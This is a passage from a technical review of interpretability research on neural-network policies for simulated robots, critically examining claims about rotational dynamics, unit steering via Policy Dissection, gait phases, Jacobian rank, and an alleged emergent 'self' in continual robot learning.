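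The arm stayed this accurate when the researchers disabled up to three muscles, a result they describe as emergent robustness. This is less surprising given that the arm has 12 separately controlled muscles to position its tip in three dimensions, and the network continually receives the tip's position, so it can correct errors without identifying the fault.

Chen and colleagues looked for rotation in the network's activity, a pattern that neuroscientists have often found in the motor cortex of monkeys. Merel and colleagues had also found it in their simulated rat, where the fastest rotation in the motor layers followed the rhythm of running. The method fits the equation

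$$\dot{x} = Mx, \qquad M^{\top} = -M$$

to the network's activity $x$ and its rate of change $\dot{x}$. The condition on $M$ means that the fitted activity can only circle around, without growing or shrinking. This method finds the most rotation-like part of any data, so some apparent rotation is always likely. Chen and colleagues checked for this with artificial data that shared the basic statistics of the real activity, and the equation fitted those data significantly less well.

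To find out what the rotation does, the researchers sent only its strongest component to the muscles. The arm then moved roughly at right angles to the target direction. They propose that the rotation makes sideways corrections during a reach. They also found that cutting the output connections of the units that contributed most to the rotation increased reaching errors more than cutting random connections did. This shows that those units matter for accuracy, but they may also carry other signals.

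The changes during training were abrupt. Around the 2,000th training episode, the arm began to reach its targets accurately, and stable rotations appeared. At about the same time, activity during movement preparation became clearly different from activity during movement, and the share of inactive units fell sharply. Similar changes occurred with different seeds, sensors and network designs, though the timing varied slightly.

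Chen and colleagues call these changes "Eureka moments" and say that their cause remains unknown. The rotations are unlikely to be necessary for the jump in accuracy, because networks without a recurrent layer also made a sudden transition, though with much weaker rotations and worse final performance. The new patterns of activity could even result from the improvement, since an arm that moves straight to a target and settles there sends back different sensor readings from one that keeps missing.

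The reward may also help explain the timing. The arm received a new target only after coming within a set distance of the current one, so a small gain in accuracy could lead to many more successes and much more reward to learn from. Training with several different distances would test this.

The ForageWorld agents mostly stayed near the start until about 20,000 iterations into training, when their behaviour also changed abruptly. The researchers report pruning connections from their sparse networks at the same point, so pruning could have contributed if the agents they tracked had those networks. A sudden change during training is different from one that appears as networks get larger. The arm study followed networks over time and did not test whether larger ones behaved differently.

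### The microprocessor objection

All these studies assume that methods from neuroscience can explain how a system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this assumption on a chip from an early Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip completely, so the researchers could compare their results with the right answer.

In one experiment, the researchers simulated the chip and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking which of three games it could still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing any one of the rest stopped some games but not others. Each transistor is a small part of a general operation, such as adding two numbers, that some games happen to need as they start. A researcher who did not know how the chip worked might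 have concluded that it contained a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The same mistake is possible with the rat's spinning jump. Merel and colleagues reported silencing the 64 motor units only in the touching task. If silencing them also stopped the rat from running along the corridor, it would be wrong to call them spinning-jump units. Merel and colleagues avoid that label and draw conclusions only about whole layers. Jonas and Kording, however, consider even finding the right region for a function only an early step towards understanding it.

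Merel and colleagues reply that neuroscientists developed these methods for brains, so the methods' failure on a chip is weaker evidence about how they would work on systems organised more like brains. They add that their analyses correctly recovered the different purposes of the core and motor layers. This is a fair reply, but the test was easy because the researchers already knew the design and the division was broad. The reply would be more convincing if analysts could identify the designs of several networks without knowing them in advance.

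Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue instead that if the methods of neuroscience cannot explain a network in which every unit can be inspected, they will be of limited use for understanding brains. This argument is a good reason to try the methods on networks, but it is not evidence that they work.

Jonas and Kording also suggest that removing parts would be more informative if the chip were performing a single operation. The Sokoban levels come close to this because they isolate one choice between two routes. The Sokoban researchers also predicted which route the agent would take after each edit, whereas the chip experiment recorded only whether a game would start.

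### The grid-cell objection

The second objection concerns the word "emergent". Grid cells are nerve cells in the brains of mammals that fire whenever the animal reaches one of many regularly spaced points, which form a triangular pattern across the floor. Several groups reported that similar units emerged in networks trained to track position from speed and direction of movement. This seemed to explain why animals have grid cells.

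Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks of varying design on this task. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a single such unit was enough for a network to be counted as having them. The result depended mainly on how the network's output represented position. Grid cells appeared when each output unit was trained to respond most strongly around one place and to be suppressed in a carefully chosen ring around it. The width of this target response determined the spacing of the grid. Grid cells did not appear when the target lacked the ring or when the network was trained to output coordinates.

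The random seed could also matter. In one set of 1,086 runs, using settings that an existing theory predicted would produce grids, only one run gave a clearly grid-like result. Two other runs with the same settings but different seeds did not.

Researchers who built some of the earlier models had argued that grids arise robustly when units cannot have negative activity. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced their main result, but only with the special targets. In a follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues questioned the theory behind this argument and suggested that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Grid-like units can also appear under other constraints, as in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*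 (2023). This widens the range of designs that work, but designers still choose each constraint.

The objection applies strongly to the position signal in ForageWorld, which disappeared when the researchers removed a single training objective. It applies less to the robot arm's rotations, which appeared with every combination of sensors that Chen and colleagues tested, although strong rotations required a recurrent layer. For the simulated rat, researchers could test the objection directly by letting the training signal for movements reach the core and repeating the similarity analysis. If strategy and movement still separated into different layers, the blocked signal could not be the reason for the separation.

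## Finding and switching on the units behind walking movements

Merel and colleagues made their simulated rat spin by overwriting the activity of a layer. A method called Policy Dissection is meant to give similar control using only one or a few units. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) presents it as a way for a person to steer a trained robot from a keyboard without retraining it.

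### From matching to steering

The researchers first run the trained policy for five episodes. They record the activity of every unit and attributes of the robot's movement, such as speed, turning rate, height and knee torque.

They then convert each recording into a spectrogram ($SG$), which shows how strongly a signal oscillates at each frequency during successive short windows of time. The mismatch between a unit $z$ and an attribute $s$ is the distance between their spectrograms:

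$$D(z, s) = \lVert SG(z) - SG(s) \rVert$$

For each attribute, the motor primitive is the unit with the smallest average mismatch. Spectrograms don't capture timing within a cycle, so a unit can match the turning rate even if its activity peaks when the robot is turning least.

Timing comes in at the next step, which determines whether raising the unit's activity should increase or decrease the attribute. The researchers measure the average phase difference $p$ between the two signals at the attribute's main frequency and calculate

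$$\rho = 1 - \frac{2|p|}{\pi}$$

This gives 1 if the signals rise and fall together, −1 if they are half a cycle apart and 0 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart.

Finally, when a person presses a key, the program overwrites the unit's output with a constant value, $v = c\rho$. The researchers usually choose the strength $c$ by trying several values and watching the robot. Some behaviours need more than one unit. To make the two-legged robot Cassie do a backflip, they set the units matched to height, pitch and knee force, and chose by hand when to release them so that Cassie would not keep flipping.

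All the tests took place in simulation:

| Robot or vehicle | Behaviours | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Cassie (two legs) | Crouching, standing on tiptoe, jumping, backflipping, changing direction | None |
| A1 (four legs) | Turning, stopping | Went 2.6 times as far among obstacles |
| ANYmal (four legs) | Turning to a set heading | About as precise as the policy's own turning command |
| Ant (four legs) | Stopping, spinning, moving sideways | None |
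| Two simple walkers (two legs) | Slowing down, hopping, jumping, front-flipping, getting up from the splits | None |
| Car | Braking, changing lane | Reached its destination in 95% of test drives, up from 75% |

Li, Peng and colleagues report no success rates for individual behaviours, so it is unclear how often pressing the backflip key produces a backflip.

The results for the A1 and the car measure how well a person and a policy work together. The A1 had learned to walk over bumpy ground without vision. When a person who could see the obstacles triggered its turns and stops, its average distance rose from 6.55 to 16.94, close to the 18.64 of a policy trained with vision on the obstacle course. In the car, people who controlled the steering and throttle directly did almost as well as those who set units, with success rates of 90% to 92%. People's judgement probably accounts for much of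 the improvement, although setting units took much less effort than direct control.

In the ANYmal test, an automatic controller, rather than a person, adjusted the unit's value until the robot faced the right way. Such a controller can turn the robot precisely using any unit that has a steady influence on turning, because it keeps correcting the remaining error. This policy had also been trained to turn on command, so its turning was not emergent.

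### What steering shows about a unit

Successful steering is stronger evidence than a matching spectrogram. A unit could match the robot's turning rate because it receives that rate as an input, even if nothing later in the network uses its output. But if setting the unit makes the robot turn, its output must influence the motors. In this limited sense, Li, Peng and colleagues are right to conclude that their method finds causes as well as correlations.

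Holding a unit at a constant value can make the robot turn, but this doesn't establish what the unit does during ordinary walking. The unit's activity normally rises and falls with each stride, and may never reach the value the experimenters set. The policy might normally turn using other units.

It is also unclear how much the matching contributed. Units in the last hidden layer feed directly into the motor commands, so setting almost any of them to an extreme value could change the robot's movement. Li, Peng and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen units. A fair comparison would tune the strength for the random units by the same trial and error.

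To test a unit's normal role, researchers could hold it at its average value and check whether the robot loses the ability to turn. In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) used this kind of lesion to study balance. They held units in a simulated ANYmal's network at their average activity over a stride, pushed the robot sideways at a chosen moment, and counted how often it recovered. The push tests one specific ability, so the result is easier to interpret than a fall during ordinary walking. A lesion with no effect, like some in Meyes and colleagues' pole-balancing policy, would be less informative because other units may compensate.

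Policy Dissection also assumes that each attribute has its own unit. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) proposes ways to measure how closely units in small policies correspond to separate behaviours. The assumption is less plausible for vision-language-action models. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that single units in these models have no nameable meaning. Researchers instead steer the models with directions found by a sparse autoencoder.

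Cassie did a backflip only when the experimenters switched on units in its policy network, choosing which units to activate, how strongly and for how long. The backflip was not rewarded, demonstrated or built in. Li, Peng and colleagues describe it as a skill discovered inside the network, but a large push to the motors could equally explain it. Any ability to land and keep walking afterwards would be better evidence of something the policy had learned.

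The researchers also claim that motor primitives emerge during training. In the car's policy, one unit came to match speed more closely at about the same time as the success rate improved. But they chose that unit because it matched speed best at the end of training. A unit chosen this way will usually have matched less well earlier, even if the network as a whole did not become more specialised. Tracking the best match at every stage of training would avoid this bias.

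### Phases and branches in a running cheetah

Policy Dissection at least changes the network, but *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, March 2026) makes a claim about a policy's internal structure without recording or changing any of its units. The paper examines one policy, with two hidden layers of 256 units, that controls the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane.

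The researchers recorded 5,000 body states, each consisting of 17 numbers such as joint angles and speeds. They compressed these to two dimensions with UMAP, the method Haarnoja and colleagues used to map their football robot's postures, and sorted them into groups. To choose the number of groups, they minimised the conditional entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p(i) \sum_j p(j \mid i)\log p(j \mid i)$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of states in group $i$, and $p(j \mid i)$ is the chance that a state in group $i$ is followed by one in group $j$. A low value means the next group is easy to predict. Among the numbers of groups tested, from 2 to 20, the value was lowest with 10.

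Yasui and colleagues call these groups phases. The robot usually passed through them in a fixed order, except after the take-off phase, when it returned to the start of the cycle 276 times and went through four extra phases 244 times. The researchers conclude that the policy "internally acquires a quasi-periodic phase structure" with branching logic.

According to the paper's transition counts, the robot stayed in the same phase from one time step to the next only about 5% of the time. Most phases therefore last a single time step in a stride of about six or ten time steps, so they are shorter than stages such as standing on one leg.

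More importantly, the groups describe the body, not the network. Any runner with a regular stride passes through similar postures in a similar order. The linear policies of Mania and colleagues also made the half-cheetah run, although they had no hidden units and applied the same weights in every posture. If the same analysis found phases and branches in one of those policies, it would show that the method can find them without any such structure inside the network.

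The evidence for branching logic comes from simpler models that the researchers fitted to the policy's motor commands. These models add up a separate contribution from each sensor reading, and explained 61% to 90% of the variation in the commands, depending on the phase. For the take-off phase, they fitted one model to the steps before a short cycle and another to the steps before a long one. The body's tipping speed had more influence in the second model. The researchers interpret this difference as the policy switching its behaviour according to that speed.

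The two models could differ even if the policy follows one smooth rule. The robot leaned further back before a long cycle, so each model was fitted to a different range of postures, where the same rule can have different effects. The body's momentum could also determine which route it takes, whatever the policy does. To test this, researchers could restart the simulation at take-off with a slightly different tipping speed, once letting the policy respond normally and once replaying the original motor commands. If the robot took the long route both times, the policy's response would not have caused the branch. Yasui and colleagues do not report any intervention experiments.

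### How broadly a policy responds

Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues examined the network itself in *Mind the Phase* (September 2026). They used its Jacobian, a table of how much each motor command changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian's effective rank measures roughly how many independent ways the commands respond to the inputs.

Suppose a robot has two motors, one for each row of the table, and two sensors, one for each column. Its Jacobian might be one of these:

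$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first, each motor responds to its own sensor, and the effective rank is 2. In the second, both motors respond only to the sum of the sensors, so the rank is 1. The third has two separate responses, but one is much weaker, and the rank is about 1.4. The general formula is

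$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where the $\sigma_i$, called singular values, are the strengths of the independent responses.

The researchers trained policies for a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot with 12 controlled joints, so the maximum rank was 12. They compared ordinary fully connected networks with a design called SimBa, which adds shortcuts around layers and keeps signals within a standard range. They trained 15 policies of each type, covering three sizes and five seeds.

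Over all states together, the average ranks were almost the same, at 9.77 for SimBa and 9.85 for the ordinary networks. A difference appeared when the researchers separated swing (at most one foot on the ground) from stance (at least three). SimBa's rank was 1.36 higher in swing than in stance, while the gap for ordinary networks was 0.11. Every SimBa policy had a larger gap than every ordinary one.

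Network size does not explain this result. The average gaps for the three sizes of SimBa network were 1.35, 1.32 and 1.39, although the largest had about four times as many parameters as the smallest. An ordinary network had a gap of 0.14, compared with 1.32 for a SimBa network of similar size.

The split between swing and stance is only a rough guide to the gait cycle. The researchers left out moments with two feet on the ground, which make up much of a trot. The stance group can also include a robot standing still, so part of the gap could reflect the difference between walking and standing. The researchers averaged the Jacobians of 64 states before calculating each rank, so a more varied group of states could have a higher rank even if the response at each moment were no broader. The result also depends on the units. With the sensor readings in their original units, the gaps were 0.30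 and −0.08, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

A large gap doesn't necessarily mean training went well. When the researchers doubled the number of training passes over each batch of data, the gap in the largest ordinary networks rose from 0.03 to 1.24, while their reward for trotting fell.

The evidence linking rank to smooth motion is correlational. Across ten policies in a separate simulation of Spot, those with a higher rank had less jitter, measured as the share of joint movement above 10 cycles per second (correlation −0.65). This was the rank over all states, so the result does not show whether the gap between swing and stance is related to jitter. The correlation was −0.10 within the ordinary networks and +0.40 within SimBa, which suggests that the overall correlation mostly reflects a difference between the two designs. SimBa policies also had less jitter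 on the real Spot, but that difference was not statistically significant. Tommaselli and colleagues say their data do not establish that raising the rank within a design reduces jitter. Training one design with and without a penalty on low rank would test this.

### A clock or an echo

A walking body repeats its movements, so its sensor readings repeat too. In a network without memory, each unit's activity $a$ depends only on the current input $s$, so for a stride of length $T$

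$$a(t) = f(s(t)), \quad s(t+T) = s(t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a(t+T) = a(t)$$

This holds for any weights, including random ones. Rush, Heckman and colleagues accordingly call the discovery of cyclic activity in a walking policy "unsurprising".

None of the networks in the three analyses above had a recurrent memory, although the A1's policy received its last three sensor readings. If the sensor readings froze, activity in these networks would stop changing almost at once, so they cannot keep time without input from the body. Their units can turn the body's rhythm into useful commands, but that rhythm comes from the interaction between network and body.

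A rhythm in a recurrent network's hidden state could come from a clock inside the network or from its inputs. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the loops in the hidden states of their maze-solving agents to the inputs. Each new attempt at the maze brings a similar series of inputs, and these repeated "kicks" pull the hidden state into a loop. After a small disturbance, the trained networks returned to the loop, but in networks with random weights the disturbance grew. A network with random weights may therefore be too weak a control for a recurrent policy, because it can fail to follow even a rhythm that its inputs supply.

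Tests that break the link between network and body are more informative:

| Change | Result expected from a clock | Result expected from an echo |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the sensor readings | Rhythm continues for a while | Rhythm stops |
| Delay the sensor readings | Rhythm keeps roughly the same period | Period changes with the delay |
| Hold the memory constant | Gait fails or changes | Gait continues |

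Failing the last test would not prove that the controller had a clock, because the memory may also help with balance. The memory has to be held constant throughout the test, since sensor input can refill it after a single reset.

Research on arm movements shows why such tests are needed. Chen and colleagues found rotating activity in the network that controlled their robot arm, and neuroscientists had often attributed similar rotations in the motor cortex to connections within it. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues questioned this in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) by training networks to control a model arm with feedback from the limb. Sani and Shanechi's commentary on that work, *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations* (2021), explains that the brain's rotations may also depend on such feedback. However, *Extrinsic and intrinsic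 dynamics in movement intermittency* describes a tracking task in which changing the feedback delay altered the timing of small corrective movements but not the rotations, so at least some of the rhythm in that task seems to have come from inside the brain.

The closest tests on walking robots are in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023), by Rush, Heckman and colleagues. They trained two recurrent policies for a simulated ANYmal, one of which recovered from much harder pushes than the other. The less robust policy kept walking when they set its memory to zero, which suggests that it relied mainly on its sensors. But it also stepped in place when they set its sensory input to zero and told the robot to stand. If no feedback reached the network, the stepping rhythm must have come from inside it. A policy may therefore be able to produce a rhythm internally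 even if it doesn't need that rhythm to walk.

The researchers also nudged the memory of the more robust policy during walking. Nudging it along the direction in which its activity was already moving shifted the timing of the gait, while nudging it at right angles to that direction had almost no effect. This shows that the memory influences the gait, but it does not establish that the memory sets the pace. Walking has no fixed timetable, so a disturbance anywhere in the control loop, even a brief push on a leg, can make all later steps early or late. Repeating the nudge with the sensor readings frozen would show whether the memory keeps time without feedback from the body.

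## The claim that a robot controller develops a "self"

The analyses of walking policies so far looked for what produces a particular movement. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for a part of the network that stays the same whatever the robot is doing. They report that such a part forms when a robot has to keep switching between skills, and they call it a self.

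The researchers use "self" in a deliberately minimal sense. John Locke tied personal identity to continuity over time, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty grounded even a basic sense of self in the living body. The researchers draw on such ideas to define a robot's self as the part of the controller that stays relatively stable as behaviour changes, while still helping the same body to act. They state that they are not claiming self-awareness or consciousness.

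The researchers use a thought experiment about swimming to explain why they expect such a part to exist. Two people must learn to swim. One has spent decades walking, running and dealing with the world, and the other has only done one task. The researchers expect the first to learn much faster, because varied experience separates knowledge of a single task from knowledge that helps with all of them. They take this general knowledge to be about the body, since "the only commonality to every task is the agent itself", a premise on which much of the paper's argument depends.

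### Three skills in rotation

The main experiments used a simulated robot with four legs and eight powered joints on flat ground. Its policy had two hidden layers of 150 units. In each of 50 cycles, the policy learned to walk forward, then to wiggle (turn on the spot), then to bob (hop up and down). Each phase ended when performance levelled off, and only the policy's weights carried over to the next.

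Between phases, the researchers changed nothing but the reward. For bobbing it was

$$r_{\text{bob}} = \beta \max(v_z, 0) - \lambda_{\text{drift}} \lVert v_{xy} \rVert - \lambda_{\text{jerk}} \lVert \Delta a \rVert^2$$

Here $v_z$ is upward speed, $v_{xy}$ is horizontal velocity, $\Delta a$ is the change in the motor commands since the previous step, and $\beta$ and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The wiggling reward replaces upward speed with turning speed but has the same two kinds of penalty. The walking reward also penalises rapidly changing torques.

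The researchers rewarded all three skills directly, so none of them is emergent. The structure inside the network may be emergent, because neither the reward nor the design specified it.

As a control, the researchers trained other policies only to walk, for the same number of phases. They ran the rotating schedule with ten seeds and the walk-only schedule with eight. They also built a small physical copy of the robot, but it only replayed joint angles recorded in simulation. The replay shows that the movements are physically possible but provides no evidence about the network.

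### How the analysis picks out a group

The procedure looks for units that are active together and then measures how much each unit changes when the robot learns a new skill.

1. Collect body states from all three behaviours and feed the same set to every policy, recording each unit's activity. Subtract the unit's average and divide by its standard deviation. Discard units whose activity hardly varies.
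2. For each pair of units in a layer, calculate the cosine similarity of their activity, $R_{ij} = \dfrac{a_i \cdot a_j}{\lVert a_i \rVert \lVert a_j \rVert}$. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.
3. Link two units if their similarity, ignoring its sign, is at least 0.70.
4. Treat every set of units connected by links as a group. The largest group in the layer is the "self", and all the other units together are the "task" region.
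5. Pair each unit in one policy with a unit in the next, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. This step is necessary because a unit's position in its layer means nothing, so the same role can turn up in a different place.
6. Give each pair a persistence score, which is the average of two similarities. One compares the unit's activity before and after the switch. The other compares its list of similarities to all the other units.

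A network of five units shows how this works. Suppose their activity in four shared states is as follows, with the averages already subtracted:

| Unit | After learning to walk | After learning to wiggle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 2, 0, −2, 0 |
| B | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| C | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 0, 2, 0, −2 |
| D | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| E | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, −1, 1 |

In the walking policy, A and B have a similarity of $4/(2.83 \times 2) = 0.71$, just enough for a link. So do B and C. The similarity of A and C is 0, but both are linked to B, so all three belong to one group. D and E form a second group because they are exact opposites and the sign doesn't count. A, B and C are the largest group and therefore the "self". They are still the largest after the switch, when the researchers define the groups for their main statistical test.

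The best pairing matches each unit with the unit that has the same letter. A, B and C have the same activity as before, so their activity similarity is 1, while for D and E it is 0.71.

The second half of the score uses each unit's list of similarities to A, B, C, D and E, in that order. For A, this list changes from (1, 0.71, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0.71, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and the cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.87. For D, it changes from (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) to (0.5, 0, −0.5, 1, 0), and the cosine similarity is 0.58. The persistence scores are 0.93 for A and C, 1 for B, and 0.64 for D and E. The average is 0.955 for the "self" and 0.642 for the "task" region, a gap of 31 percentage points.

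### What the real networks looked like

In the policies that rotated between skills, the largest group in the first layer grew early in training and levelled off at about 80 units, leaving about 60 in the task region. In the second layer, the largest group had about 30 units and the task region about 80. The analysis excluded most of the remaining units because their activity hardly varied. The gap in persistence averaged 16.9 points.

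In the walk-only policies, by contrast, the largest groups stayed very small. The persistence scores of the two regions nearly overlapped in the first layer and differed modestly in the second.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated six-legged robot that learned the same three skills and in a robot arm that learned four families of manipulation tasks. They also varied the link threshold from 0.50 to 1. The gap stayed clearly positive across the middle of this range but collapsed from 0.95 upwards, where the groups broke into fragments.

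The reported probability of such a gap arising by chance is about $10^{-5956}$. That calculation treats 916 switches between skills as independent measurements, although they come from only ten runs and each policy started from the weights of the one before. Under the much stricter assumption that each run is a single measurement and all the variation lies between runs, the standard error rises from 0.1 to about 1 point, and the gap of 16.9 points is still far from zero. The gap is therefore real, but this does not show that zero is the right value to compare it with.

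### Large groups have an advantage

The procedure gives the name "self" to the largest group, and the size of a group can affect its score.

Take a layer of 140 units and a unit that has $m$ partners, each with a similarity of 0.8 to it, and no similarity to any other unit. Now let a switch of skill change each of its similarities at random by about 0.2. The second half of its persistence score becomes roughly

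$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.64\,m}{1 + 0.64\,m + 5.56}}$$

where 5.56 is the combined effect of the 139 random changes ($139 \times 0.2^2$). A unit in a group of 80 has 79 partners and scores 0.95. In a group of 10 the score is 0.74, and a unit with no partners scores 0.39. The disturbance is the same in all three cases, but strong links drown it out. Because this is half of the persistence score, the member of the large group finishes about 10 points ahead of the member of the small one and 28 points ahead of the unit on its own.

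The 0.2 is invented, so the example shows only that group size could produce a gap about as large as the one reported. Group size would also explain why the gap was small in the walk-only policies, which had no large groups, and why it collapses at high thresholds, where the large group disappears. The pairing step may add to the effect, since a unit in a large group can be paired with many units that are nearly interchangeable with it.

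Biologists have a similar problem when they ask whether genes that are active together in one tissue are also active together in another. In *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011) repeatedly shuffle the genes' group labels at random to estimate the score expected by chance. They warn that the resulting significance levels often depend on group size, while raw scores depend on it much less.

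Persistence is a raw score, which is a strength. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues report no test with shuffled labels, but their result would probably pass one, because randomly chosen units would mix the two regions and show almost no gap. Passing would not remove the advantage in the example, which comes from how many partners a unit has. It would be more useful to publish the two halves of the score separately, or to calculate the second half from the same number of partners for every unit.

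None of this explains why a large group forms at all, or why it forms only when the robot keeps changing skills. This is the paper's most interesting finding, and it holds despite the problem with the score.

The result may have an explanation that doesn't involve a self. The shared states came from walking, wiggling and bobbing, and the robot's turning speed and vertical speed differ a great deal between these behaviours. The activations of units that respond to these differences will rise and fall together across the pooled states. A policy trained on all three behaviours may have more of these units than a policy trained only to walk. In that case, the largest group would track what the robot is doing, which is the opposite of what the researchers mean by a self. Grouping the units separately on the states from each behaviour would show whether this is happening.

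### Freezing and lesioning the group

The researchers also intervened on the groups while a policy was learning its next skill. In one test, they froze either the "self" or an equal number of units from the task region, so that those units could not change during learning. The policy performed better with the "self" frozen. In the other test, they lesioned the units, and the policy performed worse when it lost the "self".

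The freezing comparison covers 594 matched pairs of trials. When the researchers resampled the trials, they found 92.7% support for the expected direction with freezing and 91.3% with lesioning, both slightly below the usual 95% standard. Another analysis, which ranked the results within each type of switch, raised the confidence above 99%. These percentages measure how certain the direction of the difference is, so even a tiny difference could have a high percentage if it was consistent enough.

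The freezing result mostly follows from the definition of the "self". The "self" consists of units that change little when the robot learns a new skill, so freezing them should have little effect on learning. Freezing the task region prevents the units that normally adapt from changing. The test still confirms that the persistence score identifies something that matters for learning, which a flawed score might not have done.

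The lesion test checks whether the stable part of the network is also useful, since a part could be stable but useless. But the comparison matches the two sets of units only by number. When units' activity rises and falls together, their effects on the next layer can add up, so removing 30 of them may disturb the network more than removing 30 unrelated units. A fairer comparison would lesion an equally large group of co-active units that had not persisted.

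If both results hold up, they would show that the policy has a stable part that it relies on for several skills. Calling that part a self also requires showing that it concerns the body.

### What else stayed the same

The three tasks shared more than the robot's body. The ground was always flat, gravity was constant, and the sensor readings and motor commands kept the same format. All three rewards penalised abrupt commands in some form, and two penalised sideways drift. Units that smooth the robot's movements would be useful in every phase, so there would be little reason for training to change them, even if they represented nothing about its legs. Merel and colleagues also found activity shared between tasks in their simulated rat, and they interpreted it as representing movements.

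The walk-only control shows that switching skills produces the pattern, but not whether the stable region represents the body, the ground or the penalty on jerky commands. When the task never changes, there is little pressure on any part of the network to reorganise, so no region can stand out as the stable one.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have found only a "generic shared backbone", meaning a set of features that happens to be useful for several tasks. They reply that such a backbone would stay stable but would not help the same body to act across all three behaviours, as their definition requires. This reply is hard to accept, because tasks share features that help with each of them, and losing those features would damage performance on each.

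A layer could meet both parts of the definition without having learned anything about the body or anything else. For example, a policy could have a first layer with random weights that never change and a second layer that learns each skill in turn. The first layer would be perfectly stable, and freezing it would not hurt performance. Lesioning it would cripple the robot, because all the sensor information passes through it.

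### Changing the body instead

The missing experiment is to change the robot's body while keeping its tasks the same. Researchers could lengthen its legs or lock one of its knees, and still have it walk, wiggle and bob. A group that represents the body should then change more than the rest of the network, and it should change less when researchers alter gravity or the slipperiness of the ground instead. If it responded to all these changes alike, "self" would be the wrong name for it.

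None of the paper's experiments changed a robot's body while keeping the same policy. The six-legged robot and the arm have different bodies, but each had its own policy. These replications show that the pattern recurs in other robots, but they don't establish what the stable group represents. As a next step, the researchers suggest studying robots whose bodies are repaired, extended or rebuilt.

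Keeping the body fixed also rules out the simplest kind of probe. Akkaya and colleagues could test whether their robot hand's memory encoded the size of a cube because the size varied between simulated worlds. This robot's leg length never varied, so a probe has no variation to predict. A policy can suit legs of a certain length without any unit whose activity represents that length, because the information can be stored in the weights.

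Other projects have varied the body. *PolyMorph* (2026) describes a single walking policy for robots with different numbers of legs and different builds. Its internal representations cluster by leg number and body structure, and those of Raibo2 and Hound, two robots similar in size and movement, lie close together. This is more direct evidence that the policy contains information about the body than stability across tasks is. However, the clusters don't show that the policy discovered this information, since its graph-based design may supply each body's layout from the start, or that the policy uses it.

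In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), the researchers varied the robot's joint limits and mass distribution, then trained a separate module to predict such properties, including trunk mass. They could check the predictions because they knew the true values. Knowledge of the body was an explicit training target here, so it was not emergent.

Lipson's laboratory has also deliberately built robots that model themselves. Columbia Engineering describes robots that learned the structure of their bodies by watching their own movements through a camera, then used this knowledge to plan actions and overcome damage. Recovering from damage is a demanding test of a self-model because an outdated model of the body would lead to bad plans. The stable group in the walking, wiggling and bobbing robot has not yet been tested in a comparable way.

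### Too small for a claim about size

The researchers saw the same separation in networks with one, two or three layers and 100 to 250 units per layer, and with several activation functions (the formulas that turn a unit's input into its output). This makes it less likely that the result depends on one network design.

A "self" of this kind, whatever it represents, doesn't need a large network. The main policy has only 22,500 connections between its two hidden layers, and the widest setting would have 62,500. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues don't claim that size produced the group identified as the "self", and a range this narrow could not support such a claim. The range is also too narrow to show what would happen in a far larger network, where the largest group might grow with the layer or split into several groups of similar size. If it split, the rule that the largest group is the "self"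 would choose one almost arbitrarily.

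## Very deep networks and sudden changes in behaviour

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues tested networks of only one to three layers. Wang and colleagues trained networks of 4 to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots, so theirs is the most direct test here of whether size produces new behaviour. Earlier reinforcement-learning papers had typically found that larger networks brought small gains, on tasks where small networks already had some success. Wang and colleagues report that scores jump at a "critical depth" and that the robots behave differently on either side of it.

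### Learning from where the robot ended up

The robots learn by contrastive RL, a method that needs no hand-written reward. At the start of each attempt, the policy receives a goal, such as a position to reach or a place to push a cube to, and has 1,000 steps to reach it. Early in training it rarely succeeds, but the critic learns from wherever it ends up.

The critic consists of two networks. One turns the robot's state $s$ and action $a$ into a list of 64 numbers, $\phi(s,a)$. The other turns a goal $g$ into a list of the same length, $\psi(g)$. Each list is a point in space, and the critic's score depends on how close the two points are:

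$$f(s,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(g) \rVert$$

A high score means that the robot is likely to reach the goal after taking that action. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would give the highest scores to the least likely goals.)

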